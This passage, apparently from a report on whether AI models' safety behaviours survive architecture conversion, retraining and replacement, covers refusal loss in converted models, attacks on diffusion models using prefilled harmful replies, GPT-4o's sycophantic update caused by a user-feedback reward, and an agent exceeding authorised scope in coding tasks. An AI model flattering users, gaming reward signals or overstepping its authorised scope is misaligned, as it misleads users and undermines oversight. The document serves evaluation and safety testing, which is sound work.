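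How much of a model's implicit behaviour survives copying may therefore depend on how much of the original weights the copy keeps. Conversions that reuse most of those weights would fall near the low end of this scale, though Lee and colleagues did not test any.

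## Transformers converted to linear attention and to diffusion

A converted model keeps most of the original's weights, so it may keep more of the original's implicit behaviour than a student built on a new base would. But conversion replaces attention, and refusals rely on attention to carry information from the user's request, and often from a system prompt, to the reply.

### Softmax attention and its linear replacement

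Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all chat models, alternate attention layers with MLPs. In an attention layer, every token produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values so far,

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d),

where i runs over the tokens up to t and d is the number of entries in each query and key. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. Engineers call this way of turning scores into weights softmax. The model has to keep every earlier key and value and compare each new token with all of them, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

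Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ, the feature map, turns a query or key into another vector. The query then comes outside the sum:

oₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀSₜ / φ(qₜ)ᵀzₜ, with Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ).

S and z are running totals whose size never changes. Once the model has added a token to them, it can discard that token's key and value.

The replacement is only approximate, because a feature map that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many entries (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention to Mamba*). One shortcut is to keep only the first few terms of the series eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + …, but this loses useful properties of softmax. Suppose one relevant earlier token has a score of 5 and 99 others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the relevant token e⁵/(e⁵ + 99), or 60 per cent of the weight. With 1 + x in place of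 the exponential, it gets 6/(6 + 99), or about 6 per cent. Adding the next term causes a different problem, since a score of −3 then gets more weight (2.5) than a score of 0 (1). Newer methods therefore train the feature map to imitate the original model's attention. Moudgil and colleagues converted a billion-parameter model this way and brought its perplexity to 14.01, against 13.86 for the original, though gaps remained on some tasks that depend on recalling earlier text.

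A running total of fixed size can also hold only a limited amount of information. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could retrieve facts hidden in long texts. At 16,384 tokens, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B always found a single hidden fact, while their converted copy found it 2.4 per cent of the time. The architecture may not be the only cause, because their training texts were at most 4,096 tokens long and an unconverted model also got worse at long texts when they fine-tuned it further. In a long conversation, a model also has to retrieve its system prompt from far back, so long conversations are a sensible place to look for lost dispositions.

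### Matching each layer, then the whole model

Most conversions follow a recipe close to that of RADLADS, which fits each new layer to the one it replaces and then fits the whole model to the original's final probabilities. Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Perplexity Lies* that the second step is needed because layers trained separately make small errors, which build up when the layers run one after another. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) adapted the recipe for hybrids, which keep some of their softmax attention. They took all their training text from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and needed 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of the number used to pretrain the Qwen3 models they converted.

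They kept a quarter of the attention layers. To choose which, they replaced one layer at a time and measured how far the model's recall from context and its common-sense scores fell. Each layer then got the score

s = (drop in recall) / (drop in common sense + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the layers with the highest scores stayed. Li et al. (2026), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, instead estimate each layer's importance by training briefly on generic text. Neither method checks refusals, so a layer that mattered mainly for refusing could look like a good one to replace.

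### A new component that did almost nothing

Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues showed in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (October 2025) that a converted model can score well while hardly using its new linear attention. They studied hybrids in which every layer has two branches. A sliding window applies softmax attention to the latest 64 tokens, linear attention handles everything older, and the layer combines the two outputs in equal shares. They converted two models with the popular LoLCATs method, then switched off one branch at a time. They also ran the test on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the LoLCATs developers had published. The table shows the percentage of the original's average score that each version kept on six multiple-choice tests.

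| Active part | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (published copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window and linear attention | 95.9 | 94.7 | 97 |
| Window only | 96.0 | 92.3 | 98 |
| Linear attention only | 51.0 | 47.0 | 47 |
| No attention at all | 50.4 | 47.9 | 46 |

The Mistral copy with only linear attention averaged 34.8 per cent on the six tests, against 68.3 for the original. It kept 51 per cent of the original's score but was close to guessing, which averages about 33 per cent because two of the tests offer two answers and the others generally offer four. In Llama-3-8B the linear branch did contribute something, since switching it off lowered the score by 2.4 points.

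The usual benchmarks didn't reveal the problem because many of their questions are short. In WinoGrande, for instance, a model chooses which of two nouns completes a passage of one or two sentences. Even in the models that Benfeghoul and colleagues later repaired, WinoGrande scores were the same with the linear branch on or off, probably because the whole question fits inside the window, leaving the linear branch nothing to process.

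The likely cause was the training objective. LoLCATs trains the two branches so that their combined output matches the original's attention. If A is the output of the original's attention, W the window's and L the linear branch's, the loss is roughly

‖A − ½(W + L)‖²,

which constrains only the sum. The window already uses softmax and sees the most recent words, which often matter most, so the linear branch can stay nearly useless without raising the loss much. Benfeghoul and colleagues tested this on Mistral by training linear branches with different objectives and running each one alone. The combined objective produced a branch that kept 51.9 per cent of the original's score, barely more than no attention at all. A branch that had to match the original's full attention by itself kept 69.2 per cent.

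The simplest repair trains the linear branch alone and adds the window only when the model is in use. The Mistral copy then kept 96.7 per cent of the original's score, but only 90.3 per cent with the linear branch switched off. Another repair, HedgeCATs, follows this training with fine-tuning on both branches together, which must be short because the model gradually returns to relying on the window. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, the Llama-3-8B copy fell from 96.7 to 95.5 per cent, while its window alone improved from 92.6 to 93.1. The last repair randomly disables the window during fine-tuning, 90 per cent of the time at first and half the time later, so that the model has to learn to use the linear branch. With this method, the Mistral copy kept 97.1 per cent with both branches and 93.8 per cent with the window alone.

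These tests would still be poor at catching the fault, since even a repaired Mistral copy keeps more than 90 per cent of its score without its linear branch. Some individual tests are more sensitive. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, switching off the linear branch in the simplest repair cut Mistral's score from 70.6 to 51.2. Removing the linear branch also showed its contribution more clearly than running it alone. After the same training, the Llama-3-8B copy kept 48.5 per cent of the original's score with only the linear branch, barely more than the 47.9 per cent it kept with no attention. With both the branch and the window it kept 95.2 per cent, and removing the branch lowered this to 86.7 per cent.

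Benfeghoul and colleagues did not test refusals, but their result suggests how a safety test could mislead. A one-line harmful request and a short reply would fit in the attention window, as the benchmark questions did. In a longer conversation, the system prompt and the original request soon fall outside it. Information can still travel further by passing from layer to layer. With 32 layers and a 64-token window, it could in principle travel up to 32 × 64 = 2,048 tokens, but Hauzenberger and colleagues note that the effective reach grows much more slowly than that. An unrepaired copy might therefore refuse normally in a short test but lose access to its instructions during long conversations in real use.

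### A warning about alignment

Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment added in post-training, because the text they train on resembles pretraining data. They say all existing methods for distilling models into hybrids share this shortcoming, and they leave open how to recover the behaviour efficiently. Their tests mainly covered common-sense reasoning and recall from long texts, so the warning is only a prediction. A brief search found no study that measured refusal or honesty in the same model before and after such a conversion, though one may exist.

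Refusal may survive conversion because the converted model starts with the original's MLPs, which research suggests contain most of the machinery for refusing. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplants attention weights or MLP weights between base models and their safety-trained versions, and locates refusal mainly in the MLPs and the middle layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes attention as detecting that a prompt is harmful and the MLPs as turning that detection into a refusal.

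But the MLPs can respond only to what the new attention layers pass on. A squared-error loss also puts little weight on errors along directions that vary little, such as the refusal direction in OLMo-3. And many recipes retrain the MLPs in the later stages, on web text that seldom calls for a refusal. This evidence is therefore no substitute for testing a converted chat model on harmful requests.

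### Copies that choose well and write badly

Developers have measured instruction-following, which post-training also adds, and found that it often falls sharply even when knowledge scores do not. The drop goes unnoticed partly because most benchmarks are ranking tests, where the tester supplies the possible answers and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, rather than having the model write its own, as a writing test does. Kostelec and colleagues compared published ranking scores for QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a conversion of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with results from their own writing tests of the converted model.

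| Test | Original, ranking | Copy, ranking | Original, writing | Copy, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| Harder science questions | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics | | | 90.2 | 17.4 |
| Programming | | | 85.4 | 31.7 |
| Following instructions | | | 71.4 | 46.6 |

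On the four tests with both kinds of score, the copy was 0.2 points behind the original in ranking and 20.8 points behind in writing. One reason may be that a model has to continue from its own mistakes when it writes. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable mistake, only 13 per cent of 200-token answers would avoid one. Some of the gap may also come from answers in the wrong format, which an automatic scorer can't parse.

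A multiple-choice safety test measures whether a model recognises a risk, but a refusal is text that the model generates. A converted model could therefore score the same as its original even if it had stopped refusing.

Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, diagnosed narrow damage in a converted model. Bao replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base and trained the copy on general text. After this training, the copy predicted text almost as well as the original, but it scored only 28.8 per cent on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, compared with 50.6 for the original and 25 for guessing. Bao then wrote 161 new questions and asked each one four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. A model that can identify the correct answer should choose a different letter each time. The copy answered "A" 81 per cent of the time, and on 106 of the questions it gave the same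 letter in all four versions.

Bao concluded that much of the knowledge had survived, but that the copy had lost the link between knowing an answer and naming its letter. A further 1,000 training steps, mostly on multiple-choice questions that the original had answered correctly, raised the exam score to 41.3 per cent. The copy still favoured "A", and Bao doesn't rule out some loss of knowledge. If refusal depends on a similar link between recognising harm and declining, conversion might break that too, while knowledge and perplexity still appear normal. Bao's model can't settle this because it came from a base model, which had no safety training to preserve. Bao lists unstable refusals among the final model's limitations but gives no measurements.

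### Instruction and preference training after conversion

The obvious remedy is to follow the web text with examples of the behaviour that the copy should keep. Kostelec and colleagues did this with their own conversion of Qwen3-0.6B, using replies that Qwen3 models had written to instructions and computing the loss only on the replies. After 500 million tokens, a copy trained to match the original's probabilities scored 47.5 per cent on following instructions, compared with 29.8 for a copy trained on the same replies as plain text and 57.1 for the original. The order of the two copies reversed on the ranking version of HellaSwag, where the first scored 45.0 and the second 46.1, so a developer who looked only at that test would have picked the method that did much worse at following instructions.

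The average score on writing tests also depended on the choice of examples, ranging from 26.2 to 46.9 per cent across six instruction datasets. Replies from Qwen3 models gave the highest score.

Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four converted copies of each chat model, one each for mathematics, science, programming and chat, and then averaged their weights. The resulting copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 67 per cent on following instructions, compared with 74 for the original, and the copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 69, compared with 78. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B made with RADLADS scored only 59 on following instructions, although its average on knowledge and language-understanding tests was higher than the original's (71.7 compared with 69.3).

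GPT-5.1 rated their copies higher than the originals in conversation, giving the Qwen copy 5.96 against 5.20 for its original and the Llama copy 6.05 against 5.08. These scores are an improvement, but they also suggest that the copies behave differently. Training put a weight of 0.9 on predicting the text of published datasets and only 0.1 on matching the original's probabilities, so some of the new conversational habits may come from whoever wrote those datasets.

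Hauzenberger and colleagues call a distillation lossless if the copy matches or beats the original on at least half of the chosen benchmarks. This is a reasonable measure of how widely ability survives, but a copy that no longer refused any request could meet it, so it doesn't show whether dispositions that the benchmarks leave out have survived.

Other teams also add reinforcement learning or preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. One such project, MiniCPM-SALA, used a trillion tokens, according to Kostelec and colleagues. Preference training doesn't guarantee recovery either. The Mamba-in-Llama recipe includes it, but the copy from that project that Hauzenberger and colleagues tested scored 52 per cent on following instructions, compared with 77 per cent for its original. When later training does restore refusals, it creates them from new examples,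 so the copy may decline different requests from the original.

### Refusal without a fixed writing order

Developers can also change the order in which a model writes. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, using the words already present on both sides. The procedure that runs the model decides which blanks to fill next. It can go from left to right, choose at random, or start where the model is most confident. Some diffusion models began with the weights of an ordinary language model. During training, the developer hides a random share λ of the words in a text and minimises the average of

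−(1/λ) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | visible text),

where i runs over the hidden positions, xᵢ is the correct word and q is the probability that the model gives it.

In ordinary chat models, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which works because the model generates the rest of the reply from them. A diffusion model may fill in the middle of a harmful reply before the opening, and adding "I cannot" at the start then doesn't change the words that are already fixed. Training on complete refusals also does little to teach the model what to do when a reply already contains harmful text.

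In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how far into generation safety training affects LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model. Using 150 harmful prompts with harmful replies from the base version, they computed the KL divergence between the chat and base versions as each word was filled in. The divergence was large in the earliest steps and faded quickly, whether words were filled in left to right, at random or in order of confidence. Safety training had therefore changed the words the model fills in first, wherever those words fall in the reply.

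Position seems to matter too, but researchers disagree about how. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found signs of refusal concentrated in early steps and at the beginning of the reply. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that the middle of a reply matters more for safety than its opening, although diffusion models tend to write roughly in sequence. They used reinforcement learning to train safe refusals into the middle of replies. Both papers could be right, since further training may help most somewhere other than where existing refusals appear.

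Jeung and colleagues tried to make refusal independent of the order in which the model fills in words. Their method, A2D, hides random words in a harmful reply and trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in every gap instead of the missing word. For safe replies, the model still learns to restore the original words. Because the share of hidden words varies, the model is trained to stop at every stage of writing. The table shows the average percentage of harmful attempts that succeeded across five kinds of test, from plain requests to prompts that supply part of the reply.

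| Model | As released | After ordinary refusal training | After A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2 | 51.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream | 40.2 | 36.4 | 2.8 |

As released, Dream gave harmful answers to only 0.2 per cent of plain requests, but to 84.4 per cent of prompts that contained parts of a harmful reply with gaps between them. It would therefore have looked almost perfectly safe on a simple refusal test. A2D reduced both figures to zero. It worked less well against requests disguised as something else, which still succeeded between 9.4 and 22.1 per cent of the time.

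There was little loss in other abilities. LLaDA's general score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 and its mathematics score from 41.4 to 40.6, while its programming score rose. Jeung and colleagues also report no wrongful refusals on a set of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. One optional setting changes how the model refuses, by stopping it before it writes anything if the end marker is probable enough at the first step. Refusals are then up to 19.3 times faster but give the user no explanation.

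These experiments started from finished diffusion chat models because the models' developers had not published their safety training methods. The results show that safety training can be adapted to models that generate text in any order, but they do not show how much of an ordinary model's refusal behaviour would survive conversion to a diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues reduced successful attacks on LLaDA and Dream without any training, by changing only the filling procedure. Signs of refusal that persist through the early steps are now fixed as words before they can be replaced. The refusal rate can therefore vary with the program that runs the model, even when the weights are the same, and a refusal test applies only to the writing order the tester used.

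## OpenAI's GPT-4o: an update withdrawn and a model replaced

A developer can also change a product's dispositions by training its model further or replacing it with a successor. Neither strictly copies the model, but in both cases it is tempting to assume that the old dispositions remain, because a new version that does well on the usual tests seems to have lost nothing important. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025.

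### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and spent the next day or so restoring the previous version.

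OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what changed in training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

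A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the old signal stays in place. Let the total reward be

R = w · P + (1 − w) · F

where P is the primary signal, F is user feedback and w is the weight on the primary signal. Suppose that a frank reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on F, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.9, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order reverses once w drops below 0.625, and from then on training favours flattery.

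### Why the launch went ahead

The update had passed its tests, with generally good scores on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they did little to check for flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those given the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

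The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. It measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The choice is understandable, since a company that held back every update over vague unease would release very few. But the testers' unease was the only evidence before launch that the update had a problem.

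Afterwards OpenAI said problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce even subtle updates.

For the next model, OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. If the same grader supplied both the training signal and these measurements, the measurements may somewhat overstate the improvement.

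### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. By OpenAI's own measurements, gpt-5-main made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o and handled requests for help with illegal acts better. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the exploitation failures to be low in severity.

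Users began protesting within hours, many on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. OpenAI gave notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April.

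In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained the timing by saying that its newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is a poor measure of how many people valued the model, because free users could no longer choose it. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected, so even people who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

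### What users said was missing

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it as a tool. One person used it as a partner in a creative business. Another named the character they talked to Rui, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9). Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI removed the model, and users might have protested less if they could have switched when they were ready.

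Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them. In 22,879 of them, the writer gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of these posts (%) |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7 |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2 |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2 |
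| Public value and ethics | 25.2 |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4 |

A post could count towards two reasons. Both studies sampled people who were protesting, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the figures show what devoted users valued but not how many users felt the same way.

Some complaints were about ability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o to criticise fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony without being asked to. The user wrote that GPT-5 had pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't.

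### Warmth, flattery and dependence

OpenAI wanted to keep some of what these users missed, but not the flattery or the tendency to foster dependence. It acknowledged that people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed its help with creative ideas, said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

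One user told OpenAI that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression, and a company that withdraws such support may do harm. But people can value a companion that is bad for them, so their affection is not evidence that it is safe. The same reassuring reply might comfort one lonely person and deepen another's isolation, so developers may be unable to remove the dependence without also making the model less warm.

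Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each, and had a language model score every reply out of 10. Empathy scores were practically the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The differences were larger in some conversations. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. In the conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

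These results make it doubtful that newer models had become less empathetic, but they don't show that the users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Also, the empathy score measures whether a reply recognises and validates feelings, which a model could keep doing while losing the humour or rhythm that a user had grown used to.

When OpenAI made the switch in August 2025, it had little evidence about dependence because it had no launch test for it. It built one later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 50.7 per cent of the test cases on emotional reliance and 27.3 per cent of those on delusions, psychosis and mania. After an update on 3 October, the figures were 97.6 and 92.6 per cent. The gain is probably exaggerated, since OpenAI built the tests around cases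 that its existing models handled badly. The addendum gives no score for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether replacing that model reduced dependence.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that 94.5 per cent of the model's replies on emotional reliance were acceptable, down from 98.6 for the October model, and 88.3 per cent on mental health, down from 94.4. Early measurements on real conversations also suggested slightly more emotional reliance, but slightly better handling of mental health, both with low statistical confidence. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant had recovered on mental health (99.5 per cent) but not on emotional reliance (93.8). The emotional reliance results fit the idea that a warmer model encourages more dependence, though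 the models also differed in other ways.

### Safety losses between models in 2026

OpenAI has since reported clearer losses. GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, was meant to produce fewer caveats and dead ends than GPT-5.2 Instant. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the two models on difficult prompts, and the table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's content policy.

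| Type of content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| Self-harm | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Graphic violence | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 83.2 | 92.1 |

OpenAI calls the first two drops regressions and says that the two on violence have low statistical significance. On a separate health benchmark, the new model's score for handling possible emergencies fell by 10.1 points. Its score for hedging when the answer was uncertain rose by 4 points on the same benchmark, so the drive for fewer caveats may not explain the fall.

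OpenAI released the model anyway. In trials with real users, it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm. For sexual content, it relied on ChatGPT's safeguards around the model. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, these protect only the system they are part of.

A score can fall without a behaviour being lost. In April 2026, GPT-5.5's score on hateful content appeared to have fallen from 94.3 to 86.8 per cent. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, a task its policy allows. In May, OpenAI published lower scores for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on hate (82.7 per cent, down from 90.4) and extremism (94.3, down from 100). Someone has to read the replies behind such a drop to know whether it matters.

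The same model name can also have different scores in different tables. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 65.6 per cent on non-violent wrongdoing in the March table and 90.7 per cent in the May one. OpenAI warns that the tests vary and that it retests the latest version of each older model. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if they come from the same table.

Another loss concerned agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. It later built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a very hard or impossible task, based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did. As with sycophancy, OpenAI wrote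 the test after the behaviour had caused trouble.

### Losses that users report and losses they don't

The clearest evidence of both GPT-4o changes came from the model's users. The sycophantic update broke a written rule that no launch test checked. No written requirement covered the model's warmth, but people had built work and habits around it, as Hyrum's law would predict. Users reacted the same way in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

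Complaints mostly reveal losses that people dislike. The users in the April A/B test preferred the model that flattered them. Few people will complain to a company that its chatbot has stopped giving medical disclaimers or has become easier to talk out of a refusal, and some will be pleased. A developer who relies on feedback will hear quickly about a change in tone but may never learn that the model has lost a behaviour meant to restrain users.

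A direct comparison doesn't depend on what users like, but it requires access to the original model. Wu points out that OpenAI never published a dated version of the late GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. Developers could reach it only under a general name, which OpenAI withdrew on 17 February 2026, and the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that OpenAI would shut down the oldest fixed version on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's developer service altogether. In October a campaigner asked OpenAI to release the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Researchers could then compare GPT-4o with its successors indefinitely, but anyone could also run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

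## Finding a lost behaviour: regression tests and model diffing

A developer who still has the original model can look for lost behaviours before release. If somebody can name the behaviour, it is enough to run a behavioural regression test, which compares both models' responses to the same prompts. Finding behaviours that nobody has named takes model diffing, a group of methods for discovering differences between models without specifying them in advance.

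### A regression test for a copied model

The developer first lists the dispositions that matter, drawing on written rules, past incidents, users' complaints and audits of similar copies. For a chatbot that helps school pupils, the list might begin like this:

| Disposition | Prompts near the boundary | Largest acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to help with violence | Requests presented as fiction or history | Refusals fall by 3 points |
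| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous | How to kill a frozen computer program | Refusals rise by 3 points |
| Points pupils in distress towards help | Hints at self-harm in a question about homework | Referrals fall by 1 point |
| Admits not knowing about recent events | Questions about last month's news | Admissions fall by 5 points |

The list includes harmless requests to catch over-refusal. Each disposition also needs prompts that test it under conditions where copies have lost behaviour before, such as other languages, long conversations, a missing system prompt, or a reply that already begins by complying.

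Many of the prompts should lie near the boundary, where the original sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, because a small shift is easier to detect there. Suppose each prompt has a score z, the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and copying lowers every score by 0.5. The refusal rate falls from 50 to 38 per cent on prompts the original refuses half the time, but only from 99 to 98.4 per cent on prompts it almost always refuses. With 400 independent answers from each model, the 12-point fall is about three and a half standard errors, while the 0.6-point fall is less than one. Clear-cut prompts are still necessary, because failures on them would be worst.

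If a tester chooses these prompts by asking the original model each question once and keeping the ones it refused, some will be questions that it refuses only half the time. Even an identical copy would comply with about half of those, which would look as if it had lost the behaviour. The tester therefore has to discard the answers used to choose the prompts and ask the original the chosen questions again.

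The developer then runs the original, the copy and a null build on the same prompts. The null build has an alteration that should not matter, so comparing it with the original shows how many verdicts change anyway.

The developer should also decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, and pass the copy only if the test rules out a larger one. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, because almost any copy can meet that requirement if the test is small enough. Suppose the limit is a 3-point fall in refusals and the two models' verdicts differ on 17 per cent of prompts, about as often as Kaya found for Llama and its 4-bit copy on jailbreaks. With n prompts, the standard error of the change is about √(0.17/n). For 100 prompts that is 4.1 points, so the test could not rule out a 3-point fall even if it measured no change. The test needs about 1,170 prompts to give a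 copy whose true refusal rate is unchanged an 80 per cent chance of passing at 95 per cent confidence.

Testing many dispositions makes false alarms likely. If a developer checks 20 unchanged dispositions for a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest remedy is to use new prompts to retest any disposition that raises an alarm, as Kaya did.

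### How much a clean result rules out

Some failures are so serious that the acceptable rate is close to zero, but testing reveals little about very rare events. As with GitHub's merges, if n independent prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A test with 3,000 prompts and no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above 0.1 per cent. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 prompts with no failures. A single failure in n prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

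Two models can both pass a safety test without being equally safe. If the original fails once in a million prompts and the copy once in 1,100, the copy fails about 900 times as often, but both would probably pass a test with a few hundred prompts.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the developer cares about. Three thousand prompts made by changing a few words in 100 templates may be little more informative than 100 prompts, for which the bound is 3/100, or 3 per cent. A bound measured on English prompts doesn't apply to Korean ones, however many English prompts the developer tests.

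A tester who can see the models' probabilities can get around part of this limit by checking how likely a compliant opening is, since refusal usually depends on the first few tokens. If the probability of opening with "Sure" rises from one in a million to one in 2,000, the tester can see this directly, whereas only one or two of 3,000 sampled replies would open that way. But this works only for openings the tester has thought of, and Kadadekar found that copies which had lost refusals also worded their remaining refusals in new ways.

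### Measuring whether a model recognises danger

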